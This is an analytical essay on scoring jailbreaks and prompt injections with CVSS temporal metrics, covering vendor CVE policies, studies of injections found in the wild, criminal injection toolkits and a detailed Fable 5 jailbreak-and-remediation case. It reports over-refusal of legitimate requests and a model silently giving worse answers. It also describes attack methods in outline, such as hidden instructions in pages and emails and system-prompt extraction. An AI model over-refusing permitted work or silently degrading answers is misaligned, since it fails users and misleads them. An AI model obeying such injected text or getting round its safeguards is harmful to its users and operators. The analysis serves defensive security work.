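A harm rating of "high" also can't be meaningfully multiplied by 0.95, and turning the categories into numbers doesn't help much. On a scale from 0 to 4, an official fix would lower a 4 to 3.8, which isn't a level on the scale. FIRST doesn't let others change its formulas, so a harm score run through the temporal equation wouldn't be a CVSS score anyway.

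It would be simpler to report the temporal values without multiplying them, since the vector string keeps them even when the score is 0. If a jailbreak's vector ends in E:F/RL:T/RC:C, a reader learns that a working exploit is available, that the vendor has issued a temporary fix and that the report is confirmed. Those three labels could be useful next to a separate rating of harm.

### Where vendors draw the line

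Microsoft and OpenAI both separate security flaws from unwanted output, roughly where the CVSS impact metrics would.

Microsoft's November 2024 severity classification for AI systems rates a prompt injection by what the attacker gains. An injection that steals another user's data, or performs privileged actions as that user, is critical if it needs no action from the victim and important if it needs at least a click. If the attacker can only influence what the model writes, Microsoft calls it a content-related issue and assesses it separately under its responsible AI principles. So an injection that only skews an apartment recommendation gets no security rating from Microsoft, even though CVSS could treat it as a loss of integrity.

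Microsoft describes the classification as a guideline and doesn't seem to apply it mechanically. It labelled SearchLeak critical even though the victim had to click a link.

OpenAI (2025) is more explicit about jailbreaks. Its November 2025 policy on CVE identifiers covers flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data. It excludes what it calls AI model safety vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, and directs people to report those through other channels. The exclusion affects only who handles the report and whether it gets an identifier, so OpenAI can still treat a jailbreak as urgent.

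The same policy keeps many prompt injections out of the CVE catalogue. OpenAI generally assigns identifiers to flaws in software it distributes, but not to problems on its own servers. Microsoft does publish records for such problems, as it did for EchoLeak. The CVE Board (2024), which oversees the catalogue, noted that Google had adopted the practice too.

### What the CVE Program accepts

OpenAI's refusal is not necessarily final. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), a vendor that can assign CVE identifiers gets the first opportunity to do so for its own products. If it declines and the flaw is already public, a body higher up in the program must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If that body finds one, it must have someone else assign the identifier.

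It is unclear how that body would rule on a jailbreak. The program defines a vulnerability partly as a weakness whose exploitation harms confidentiality, integrity or availability, which would exclude most jailbreaks. But the definition also includes conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy", and someone could argue that a vendor's ban on weapons advice is a security policy. If the program accepted that argument, a jailbreak could have a CVE identifier and a CVSS score of 0.

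Under another of the program's rules, getting past a detector shouldn't count as a vulnerability unless, for example, the product explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails to. The rule makes sense for antivirus software, which always misses something. Applied to AI, it would exclude most prompts that slip past a safety classifier. But a vendor that announces its classifier now blocks a particular technique has made that kind of explicit claim, so if the technique still works, the bypass may qualify more easily.

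The program also forbids its members from basing their decision solely on a product's use of AI. It has otherwise been slow to settle the matter. In December 2024 its AI working group was preparing a survey on what in AI is "CVE-able", and one board member worried that outside organisations would set the boundaries if the program didn't. By October 2025 the group had a draft playbook that covered prompt injection, among other topics. The group told the CVE Board (2025) that most problems arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves.

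NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* compares a jailbroken model to a database whose data an attacker extracts through a badly written website. The database did what it was designed to do, so the flaw is in the website. NVIDIA argues that a jailbroken model likewise applies its parameters as trained, and the fault lies with the application that failed to detect or limit the hostile prompt. Since nearly all models are susceptible to such attacks, assigning an identifier to one model would add no new information. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for a model deliberately poisoned during training.

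The point about usefulness is sound, since an identifier for "this model can be jailbroken" would be worthless. But the argument that the model works as trained would also exclude ordinary software bugs, because buggy software runs as written. Some jailbreaks are also specific enough to track. Anthropic's response to the Amazon report on Fable 5, for example, involved one reported technique, one new classifier and a date on which the fix went live. NVIDIA's reasoning doesn't really count against an identifier in such a case, because the identifier would apply to the hosted product, including the classifier, rather than to the model's parameters.

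Meanwhile, people are assigning identifiers case by case. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* listing has 29 flaws under the weakness type created for prompts to language models. The true number is higher because vendors sometimes choose other types, as Microsoft did for EchoLeak. One of the 29, published in November 2026, lets a logged-in user of OpsTree REMS make the product's chat assistant reveal its system prompt by telling it to ignore its rules. It is recorded as prompt injection, but in the narrower usage it is a jailbreak because the attacker is the user. The security company VulnCheck gave it an identifier, whereas Microsoft's classification puts system-prompt extraction out of scope, however sensitive the prompt is.

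The OpsTree flaw exposes something its operator meant to hide, so a scorer can give it a confidentiality impact and a Base Score above zero. A jailbreak that makes ChatGPT produce dangerous text has no such impact, and OpenAI's policy excludes it from the CVE catalogue. A prompt injection that steals a ChatGPT user's data would have a Base Score above zero. But because the flaw is on OpenAI's servers, it would generally get no CVE identifier, and customers would have no CVE record to check for a fix.

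## Exploit maturity: when the exploit is a piece of text

Exploit maturity rests on the idea that attacks on a flaw get easier in steps, as they usually do with ordinary software. For example, a researcher shows that a malformed file crashes a program, which proves the flaw exists but is of little use to an attacker. Somebody then has to turn the crash into control of the machine, get the attack working on other versions of the program and package it so that people without much skill can run it, and many flaws never get that far.

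A jailbreak can skip most of this. If a paragraph of text gets a chatbot past its safeguards, a researcher who publishes that paragraph has published a finished exploit.

### The values and what they require

FIRST's criteria for the values in each version are roughly these:

| Version | Value | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | Unproven | No exploit code is available, or the exploit is only theoretical |
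| 3.1 | Proof of concept | Code or a demonstration exists, but it doesn't work everywhere and a skilled attacker may have to change it substantially |
| 3.1 | Functional | Available code works in most situations where the flaw exists |
| 3.1 | High | Code works in every situation or spreads by itself, or attackers need no exploit and the details are widely available |
| 4.0 | Unreported | Nobody knows of public exploit code, reported attempts or public tools that make attacks easier |
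| 4.0 | Proof of concept | Exploit code is public, but nobody knows of attempts or of public tools |
| 4.0 | Attacked | Somebody has reported an attempt, successful or not, or a tool that makes attacks easier exists, publicly or privately |

Exploit maturity in version 3.1 measures how well the exploit works, whereas in version 4.0 it mostly measures whether anyone has tried it. The 4.0 wording suits language models slightly better in one respect, because FIRST now mentions exploitation "instructions" as well as code.

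The next table applies these criteria to a jailbreak and to a prompt injection as each becomes better known. The placements are an interpretation of FIRST's wording, which doesn't mention either attack.

| Stage | Jailbreak | Prompt injection | v3.1 | v4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | A researcher suspects that a kind of role-play would work | A researcher notices that an assistant reads calendar invitations | Unproven | Unreported |
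| Private report | The vendor receives a working prompt | The vendor receives a working invitation | Unproven | Unreported |
| Partial publication | A paper describes a method that experts must adapt to each request | A talk shows the attack on one unusual set-up | Proof of concept | Proof of concept |
| Full publication | A prompt that works when pasted appears on a forum | An invitation that works on most installations appears online | High for the jailbreak, Functional for the injection | Proof of concept |
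| Use | Forum members report trying it | Attackers send it to real users | High, if the injection is widespread | Attacked |

A privately reported exploit stays at the lowest value, Unproven, even if it works, because "available" seems to mean available to attackers. Microsoft apparently reads it that way, since it scored EchoLeak as Unproven even though Aim Security had a working attack.

The jailbreak scores High once it is fully published, because version 3.1 assigns that value when "no exploit is required (manual trigger)" and the details are widely available. A manual trigger is a step that anyone can carry out by hand, and pasting a paragraph into a chat window surely qualifies, even if the prompt could itself be called an exploit.

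### Why popular chatbots would stay at the top

In both versions, FIRST tells scorers to assume that the attacker already knows about the flaw. If the flaw is a bug in how a program handles memory, the attacker still has to do most of the work of writing an exploit. With a jailbreak, the text that describes the flaw is often the exploit itself, so an attacker who knows about the flaw can already exploit it.

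The later steps are also hard to separate. A new prompt might stay at Proof of concept for only an afternoon, because under version 4.0 a reported attempt is enough for Attacked, even if it fails. When somebody posts a prompt for a popular chatbot, curious readers will paste it in, and the first one to reply that it worked (or didn't) has reported an attempt. A website that collects such prompts for copying is also arguably a tool that makes attacks easier, in which case Attacked applies before anyone replies.

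Criminals also discuss jailbreaking public AI models, in threads that the security company Sophos found on underground forums. If a scorer treats "this chatbot can be jailbroken" as the flaw, those threads are enough to rate any well-known chatbot High or Attacked, and it's hard to think of an event that would lower the rating. Since an undefined metric counts as the top value, the resulting score is the same as if the scorer had no information at all.

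Scoring each technique separately helps, and is closer to how CVSS is meant to be used, since CVSS rates individual flaws. But the definition of Attacked has no time limit. A technique that two people tried in 2025 gets the same value as one that thousands use every day. Ordinary software has the same problem. *The EPSS Model*, from FIRST's forecasting team, describes exploitation as "bursty, often sporadic" and says that a bare report of it doesn't reveal when, how often or how widely it happened.

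### Techniques that take skill

Not every jailbreak is mature when it first appears. Some techniques need a long conversation in which the attacker reacts to each refusal. Others work once in dozens of tries, or work for one forbidden request and have to be rewritten for the next. Version 3.1's proof-of-concept level, which refers to "substantial modification by a skilled attacker", describes such techniques quite well.

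Prompt injections often need more adaptation than jailbreaks. Text that hijacks one company's email assistant may not work on another's. The attacker has to get the assistant to read the text, find out which data and tools the assistant can reach, and find a way to receive the stolen data. SearchLeak, the Copilot flaw that Varonis reported, required chaining three bugs.

Criminals seem to find the work difficult. According to Sophos, members of their forums ask one another for help with everything from basic set-up to practical technique, and appear to have a gap in their knowledge. This is consistent with published techniques still taking some skill to use.

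Suppose two techniques both get a chatbot to write scam emails. Anyone can paste the first, which works nine times in ten. The second took a specialist 30 hours to develop, works once in 40 tries and needs rewriting for each new request. Under CVSS 3.1, the first can be rated High and the second Proof-of-Concept. Under version 4.0, both become Attacked as soon as anyone reports trying them, even though a vendor should deal with the first one sooner.

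A scorer would need four kinds of evidence to tell such techniques apart reliably. One is the number of expert hours, which is only informative if the scorer separates inventing a technique from reusing it. Thirty hours of work does not hold back later attackers if it produces a prompt they can paste, but it is a real obstacle if every new target requires it, at least until somebody automates the search, as PAIR does for some jailbreaks.

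The number of attempts per success also affects exploit maturity. A technique that works once in 40 independent tries has a 22% chance of working at least once in ten (1 − 0.975¹⁰). If the vendor suspends accounts after ten blocked requests, most people who try it will lose their account before it works. Without suspensions, an attacker can leave a script running overnight, so the low success rate hardly matters.

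The scorer should also know whether the technique works on tasks its inventor didn't use to develop it. A prompt tuned on ten requests may succeed on all ten and fail on others. Whether the technique works on new tasks is the nearest equivalent to the question in version 3.1 of whether code works in "most situations", and a vendor can test it by running the prompt on new requests.

The last is observed use, which shows whether attackers think the technique is worth their time. Its absence should count for less than its presence, because attackers may be using a technique that nobody is in a position to notice.

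### Injections on the web and in email

Prompt injections are easier to count than jailbreaks because researchers can search public web pages for them. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases. They discarded more than half of the 27,860 matches, many of which came from harmless pages such as tutorials about prompt injection. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Two further search services brought the total to 15,387.

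Only 13 of these tried to extract secrets or a system prompt. More than half tried to disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce junk such as strings of random numbers. About 4,100 tried to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and about 3,100 tried to expose bots. In the archive, four-fifths came from the sites' own operators, who mostly seem to have been annoyed by scrapers.

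The injections also didn't work very well. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, Khodayari and colleagues found that the models followed the injected instructions at most 8% of the time, with the highest rates in smaller models reading plain text. When the models received the page with its structure intact, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. But an injection, unlike a jailbreak, can be retried without more work by the attacker, because each assistant that reads the page is another attempt. If a planted page works on 1% of readings, and the readings are independent, a hundred readings give a 63% chance of at least one success.

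The count depends heavily on what researchers treat as an injection. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, examined 217 million web responses and found 7,959 sites whose headers (technical information sent before the page) contained text aimed at AI agents. She counted only 30 injection attempts among them. Khodayari and colleagues reported 7,887 injections in headers, but they searched different data and accepted every header that matched one of their phrases.

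In April 2026 Google published the results of a search of the same public archive that Khodayari and colleagues used. Google found that malicious injections had risen by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but gave no absolute numbers. Most of the injections it found were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or attempts to drive AI agents away. A few pages contained unsophisticated injections meant to steal data or delete the reader's files. Google saw no significant use of the data-stealing prompts that security researchers had published in 2025.

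This last finding is the best evidence that the steps are still partly distinct. Those prompts had been public for months, yet criminals had apparently not used them on a large scale. Google attributes this to economics, since such attacks used to be difficult and the AI systems often couldn't carry out the malicious action reliably. It expects this to change as the systems become more capable and attackers automate their own work. The search would also have missed anything on major social media sites or in private email, which a web archive doesn't contain.

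Security companies also reported more purposeful attacks in 2026, although mostly without saying how many:

- Palo Alto Networks' research team published Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* in March 2026. One of its cases was a scam page with hidden text meant to persuade an AI system that reviews advertisements to approve it.
- In July, Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments.
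- In October, Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, described a campaign found by Barracuda, which sells email security. Each message contained an ordinary lure for the person and hidden instructions for the person's AI assistant, which could make it describe the email as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was.

There is also a small market for injection tools. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026, found sellers on closed criminal forums offering programs that generate injections for emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. Proofpoint calls the techniques experimental, and thinks an AI agent might never act on the instructions in one PDF because of where the sellers had put them.

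Under version 4.0, such a tool is enough for a rating of Attacked, because FIRST counts private toolkits and doesn't require them to work. Under version 3.1, the same tool would probably support a rating of Proof-of-Concept. The older criteria seem more sensible here. A customer would want to know that the tools are on sale, but also that Proofpoint thinks most criminals have little reason to switch while deceiving people still works so well.

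It can also be hard to tell which flaw an injection attacks. Exploit code for a web server usually fits one bug, so anyone who finds the code in a log can identify the flaw. But hidden text on a web page that tells any AI to send money attacks every assistant that reads the page. FIRST's criterion for Attacked refers to attacks on "this vulnerability", so a scorer could reasonably decide that such text justifies rating every assistant's injection flaws as Attacked, or none of them.

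### Jailbreaks in criminal use

Jailbreaks are harder to count because people try them in private conversations that normally only the vendor can log. Outsiders see forum discussions or what somebody did with the output.

The output rarely shows how the attacker obtained it. *Hackers' AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) reported in November 2026 that attackers' AI agents had discovered a previously unknown flaw in MONAI Label, a program for annotating medical images. The attackers may have jailbroken a hosted model, used an open-weight model with its refusals removed, or phrased the task so innocently that no safeguard applied. The flaw is now on the US government's list of exploited flaws, but that listing can't establish the exploit maturity of any jailbreak.

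### Whether the usual signals would pick up these attacks

Companies seldom research the exploit maturity of each flaw themselves. They rely on shared sources, and the best known are the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), the US catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) and Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC).

#### EPSS

EPSS, which forecasts whether attackers will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, works well for ordinary software. FIRST tested it on 139,473 flaws in October 2023. A company that patched everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more would have fixed 57% of the flaws, and attackers later targeted only 4% of those. Patching everything with an EPSS estimate of at least 10% would have meant fixing 2.7% of the flaws, of which attackers targeted 65%, but the EPSS rule covered only 63% of all targeted flaws, compared with 82% for the CVSS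 rule.

The forecast requires a CVE identifier. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, the version released in June 2026 covers every published CVE entry, more than 318,000 in total. Most jailbreaks have no entry, so they get no estimate. CERT/CC criticised an earlier version for the same requirement, because software suppliers often have to act before an identifier exists.

EPSS is also trained on records of past attacks, which come from decoy systems called honeypots, sensors that watch network traffic, and detection software on individual machines. These tools are good at catching exploits written as code. SC Media's *Critical Langflow AI bug exploited within 20 hours added to CISA list* reports that honeypots run by the security company Sysdig recorded attempts to exploit a flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI agents, within 20 hours of the flaw's disclosure. Such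 tools are much less likely to catch a politely worded email that an assistant misreads, or a jailbreak typed into a vendor's website over an encrypted connection.

FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* points out that unobserved attacks look the same as no attacks, and advises anyone with direct evidence of exploitation to use that instead of the forecast. If sensors miss most attacks of a certain kind, the model has few examples to learn from, and a low estimate may reflect poor detection more than a lack of attacks.

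High estimates are also hard to interpret. The change history of Microsoft's EchoLeak record shows an estimate of 0.13% in early July 2025 and 0.37% by the middle of that month. The estimate had reached 11.3% by May 2026, then fell to the 7.2% that GCVE showed in November. The peak was above the 10% threshold in FIRST's example and came about a year after Microsoft reported fixing the flaw. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* covers another Copilot flaw with the same CVSS vector, but that flaw's estimate was 0.52% in June 2026.

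The comparison isn't exact because FIRST replaced the model between those two dates, but publicity is the most likely reason for the gap. EPSS considers published exploit code and how much people discuss a flaw. EchoLeak was famous and was listed on GitHub, while STAR Labs knew of no exploit for the other flaw.

#### The known-exploited list

CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* lists three conditions for adding a flaw to KEV. The flaw must have a CVE identifier. There must also be reliable evidence that somebody ran malicious code on a system without the owner's permission, or tried to. An attack on a honeypot counts as exploitation, but a proof of concept doesn't. Finally, the affected organisation must have a clear action to take, such as installing an update or removing the product.

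A typical jailbreak meets none of these conditions. It has no identifier, the user runs no code on the vendor's system, and customers have no fix to install. A prompt injection might have an identifier, and CISA could perhaps treat hidden instructions as malicious code. But a flaw like EchoLeak would have trouble meeting the last condition, because customers had nothing to do. Read literally, the conditions would have excluded EchoLeak once the fix was in place, even if attackers had used it against hundreds of companies.

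KEV does list flaws in AI products. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reported that CISA had added one in LiteLLM, which connects applications to language models, and Langflow's flaw is also listed. These flaws are in the software around a model, and a company can patch them in the usual way.

CISA wrote the conditions under an older directive, but KEV status is still one of the four criteria for urgency in the June 2026 directive. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that approves cloud services for government use, is aligning its rules with the newer directive. A hosted model sold to a federal agency is a cloud service, so its provider could follow those rules carefully without a KEV listing ever prompting it to deal with a jailbreak.

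#### SSVC

Under SSVC, a scorer judges whether exploitation is absent, at the proof-of-concept stage or active, and combines that judgment with others to reach a decision. EchoLeak's SSVC entry listed exploitation as "none" on the day of publication. The exploit was listed on GitHub that June, but the record's history up to May 2026 shows no change to the entry. CISA recommends KEV as the authoritative source for this part of SSVC, so scorers who follow that advice will miss any exploitation that KEV leaves out.

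The scheme is easier to adapt than the other two because it consists of questions and doesn't depend on a particular data source. Mansour Bahar and Wazan applied it to 56 attacks on language models, most of which had never been given an identifier. A vendor could answer the question about exploitation from its own logs, by searching for a technique and counting the accounts that have tried it. Its customers can't do that, although CVSS 4.0 makes them responsible for choosing the exploit maturity value. For a hosted model, it would make more sense for the vendor to publish the value, along with the number of attempts behind it and the date of the most recent one.

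## Remediation level: what counts as a fix for a model

A vendor can use its logs to count how many people have tried a jailbreak and how many still succeed after the vendor has responded. The share of attempts that still succeed, the residual success rate, is a strong indicator of how good a fix is, but CVSS has no field for it. The remediation level metric has four labels, which FIRST wrote with patches in mind.

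### The four values

| Value | What must be true | Example from ordinary software |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable | No solution exists, or nobody can apply it | The vendor has gone out of business |
| Workaround | Somebody other than the vendor has found a way to limit the problem | An administrator's blog post explains which setting to change |
| Temporary Fix | The vendor has issued a hotfix, tool or workaround that it doesn't mean to be final | The vendor tells customers to switch off a feature until the patch is ready |
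| Official Fix | The vendor has a complete solution, as a patch or an upgrade | Version 2.1 closes the hole |

The four remediation level values combine who made the fix, whether it will last and whether it is complete. In ordinary software, the final patch usually comes from the vendor, stays in place and fully fixes the vulnerability. A fix for a model often comes from the vendor and stays in place but stops most attempts, not all, and none of the values describes that.

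Software patches can be incomplete too. The first patch for Log4Shell, a severe flaw found in 2021 in the logging library Log4j, left some configurations exposed. The remaining hole got its own CVE entry, so the original flaw could keep its Official Fix rating. Most jailbreaks have no CVE entry, so the remediation level on the original report also has to account for any attacks that the fix doesn't stop.

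How much Official Fix can cover depends on how strictly one reads FIRST's phrase "a complete vendor solution". The definition adds that the vendor has issued a patch or that an upgrade exists, so a lenient scorer could give the label to anything a vendor ships permanently. A filter that blocks one sentence would then get the same label as a redesigned product. The stricter reading, which requires the fix to be complete, is more useful for models. Under it, a lasting but partial vendor fix counts as a Temporary Fix. That label is misleading about how long the fix will last, but customers won't take it to mean that the problem is over.

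### What each kind of fix can earn

The levels below apply the strict reading to a jailbreak of a hosted model.

| Fix | Whom it reaches | Cost to innocent users | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed system prompt | Users of one product | Some needless refusals | Workaround from an operator, Temporary Fix from the vendor |
| Blocked phrase | Everyone behind the filter | Low | Temporary Fix |
| Safety classifier trained on the technique | Everyone using the hosted model | Can be high | Temporary Fix, or Official Fix if new variants fail too |
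| Further training of the model | Users of the new version | More refusals in general | Same as for a classifier |
| Removed tool or closed data path | Users of the product or deployment | Nobody can use the feature | Official Fix from the vendor if the harm needs that tool, Workaround from an operator |
| Weaker model for flagged requests | Anyone whose request a classifier flags | Worse answers | Same as the classifier's |
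| Banned accounts | Only the people the vendor catches | Severe for anyone banned by mistake | Unavailable |
| Withdrawn model | Everyone | Total | Temporary Fix |

Changing the system prompt is the quickest response. The school with the tutoring chatbot could add a line telling it not to give away answers while playing a character. The rest of the model's input also affects its output, so a pupil who swaps the story for a quiz show may still get the answers. The line protects only the school's chatbot, since each company that builds on a hosted model writes its own system prompt. The new line may also make the chatbot refuse to act out a scene from history.

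A phrase filter rejects any request that contains a particular string from the published prompt. It works well against attackers who paste the prompt unchanged, possibly most of them in the first week, but a translation or a few deliberate typos will get past it. False alarms are rare and mostly affect people who quote the prompt to discuss it.

A safety classifier can recognise wordings it wasn't trained on. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic builds one. The company writes a set of rules, called a constitution, about what to block and allow, creates training examples from those rules, and trains a small model on the examples. The classifier covers everyone who uses the hosted model, but it will still miss some attempts, and nobody can list them in advance.

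Classifiers can block innocent users' requests, especially when a vendor is in a hurry. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it had no classifier precise enough to separate a student's question from a weapons developer's. Over several weeks it rewrote the constitution, consulted experts and retrained the classifier, which reduced the number of biology requests diverted from Fable 5 by about 85%. Anthropic says the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use research. If so, a vendor can make a hasty fix much less disruptive for innocent users without removing it.

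Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between models, who said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions.

Further training changes the main model's parameters so that it declines by itself. Every product that adopts the new version gets the improvement, even one with no classifier, but customers who stay on an older version don't. Training can also make a model too cautious. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that in coding tests related to cybersecurity, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

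Removing a tool can prevent harm even if the model remains as easy to manipulate as before. If a jailbroken agent can delete files only through one tool, removing it stops the deletions. No requests are misjudged, but every user loses the feature. When the text itself is dangerous, there is usually no tool to remove.

Vendors may also apply a fix to some customers before others. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a change meant to stop distillation, which is training a copy of a model on its outputs. New API accounts can no longer edit Claude's earlier messages while keeping the record of its thinking, but existing accounts still can until future models arrive. A scorer can't express this difference in CVSS because the temporal metrics have to be the same for all users.

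Sending flagged requests to a weaker model makes a classifier's false positives less disruptive. When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request at launch, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user got a notice. Anthropic said that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but a chart in *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* shows a fallback rate of 100% on one test, ProgramBench, so anyone running that test was measuring Opus 4.8. The fallback does nothing about attacks the classifier misses, and when an attack is flagged, the attacker still gets whatever help the weaker model provides.

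Whether the user is notified also matters for scoring. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Fable 5 at first gave deliberately worse answers, without telling the user, to people who wanted help training frontier language models. After a backlash, Anthropic switched to openly passing those requests to Opus 4.8. If a vendor responded to a jailbreak by silently degrading answers, an outside researcher who retried the technique could mistake a poor answer for a successful attack, or conclude that the model wasn't very good.

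Banning an account stops one person but leaves the technique working for everyone else, so a ban alone leaves the flaw's remediation level at Unavailable. A ban also depends on the vendor noticing the attack, often after the fact. Anthropic therefore required customers to let it keep Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, and it admits in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that this policy had "real costs" with customers. Wrongful bans are also worse than wrongful refusals, because the person loses all access rather than one answer.

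Withdrawing the model is the only listed response that stops every attempt. It also blocks every legitimate request, so vendors seldom consider it, though Anthropic had to do it in June 2026.

### Claude Fable 5, from report to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. It shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, but the two differ in their safeguards. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations because of its skill at hacking.

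Researchers at Amazon got past those safeguards within two days. According to Anthropic, their technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the report, said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the researchers had asked questions any normal defender would ask. Anthropic also argued that other models could find the same flaws.

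*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to the Treasury secretary. The next day the administration demanded that Anthropic either fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market.

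Accounts of that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said that Anthropic received a call at 1 p.m. and was given 90 minutes but no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m.

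Anthropic and the officials then disagreed about what would count as a fix. The officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts told Herrera and Nolan that no one knows how to build such safeguards. Anthropic objected to recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow jailbreak, and warned that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases in the industry. Talks had reached an impasse by June 16.

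Anthropic resolved the impasse by training a better classifier in close cooperation with the government. Anthropic says that the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The government lifted the export controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

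A scorer following the strict reading could have recorded these levels:

| Date in 2026 | Situation | Remediation level |
|---|---|---|
| June 11 | Fable 5 is public and the technique works | Unavailable |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Nobody can use Fable 5 | Temporary Fix |
| June 30 | The new classifier exists but Fable 5 is still off | Temporary Fix |
| July 1 | Fable 5 is back with the new classifier | Temporary Fix |

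On June 11 Fable 5 already had some of the strictest safeguards on the market, but they don't count as a fix for a technique that got past them. There was no Workaround either. A company could have kept its own staff off Fable 5, but that wouldn't have stopped outsiders with accounts from using the technique.

The suspension fits Temporary Fix well, because it came from the vendor and Anthropic immediately said it wanted to restore access. It was also the most complete protection in the sequence. On FIRST's scale, though, it can't rank above a classifier that lets some attacks through, because permanence counts as much as effectiveness.

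The July 1 level is harder to defend. Temporary Fix is the safer label because Anthropic published so little evidence. Its figure covers only the specific technique in the report, and it published neither the exact failure rate nor any results on variations. The case for Official Fix is that Anthropic didn't intend the classifier as a stopgap, and if the remaining answers are useless to an attacker, the fix is complete in the sense that matters most. Microsoft's practice with its Copilot flaws suggests that it would have chosen Official Fix. A scorer could upgrade the label later if tests on new variants came out well.

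The new classifier's extra false alarms in coding and debugging were hard to avoid, because the "attack" was a request to find and fix bugs.

On September 1 Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and began allowing people to use it to find vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. Users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber safeguards. The change permitted most of what Amazon had reported as a bypass. No remediation level describes this, because Anthropic changed what it wanted to prevent and didn't repair anything. A scorer should close the part of Amazon's report that covers permitted uses and keep a level only for requests to write exploit code, which the safeguards still divert to a weaker model.

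### What a 1% leak means

"Over 99%" sounds close to complete. Whether it is depends on how often an attacker can try.

As with planted web pages, if an attack still succeeds 1% of the time after a fix, 100 independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. In general, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for n independent attempts that each succeed with probability p.

| Residual success rate | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
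|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

A vendor could truthfully say that the fix in either of the lower two rows blocks "over 99%" of attempts, but the two fixes offer very different protection against an attacker who can run automated attempts for a few hours.

The 63% figure assumes that attempts are independent, and it can be too high or too low if they aren't. Suppose the classifier consistently misses one request in a hundred and blocks the rest. Then an attacker who sends the same request 100 times still has only a 1% chance of success. But attackers usually reword the request after each refusal and may learn what set off the classifier. In that case, the hundredth attempt is more likely to work than the first, and 63% is too low.

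Anthropic has tested models against a persistent attacker. An automated attacker had 400 turns to get a model to complete a short hacking task, and could restart or rewind whenever the safeguards blocked it. SC Media reported that the attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 at launch and 56.6% of the time against Opus 4.8. If the turns were independent, which they surely weren't, the success rates per turn would be roughly 0.014% and 0.2%. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic said it hadn't seen a jailbreak succeed on more realistic ones. Still, a customer can learn much more about the risk from a determined attacker from a success rate after 400 turns than from a success rate per request.

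Account bans limit the number of attempts, but an attacker can open more accounts. With a ban after ten blocked requests and a 1% success rate, an attacker needs about ten accounts on average to succeed once. That is enough to discourage a casual attacker, but it's a small expense for an organised group. Anthropic says that companies trying to distil its models use thousands of fake accounts. A ban doesn't qualify for a remediation level by itself, but it makes a partial fix considerably better, so a vendor that reports a residual success rate should also report how many attempts users get.

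The severity of the attacks that still succeed after a fix also matters. At a 1% success rate per answer, an attack that needs 20 correct answers in a row will nearly always fail, but a single answer containing a working exploit may be all an attacker needs.

### The prompt, the technique or the outcome

Vendors can make very different claims about the same fix, depending on what they test it against. The narrowest test is whether the reported prompt still works. Anyone can run it and the result is clear, but it's nearly worthless because a phrase filter passes it, and an attacker can defeat the filter by changing a word.

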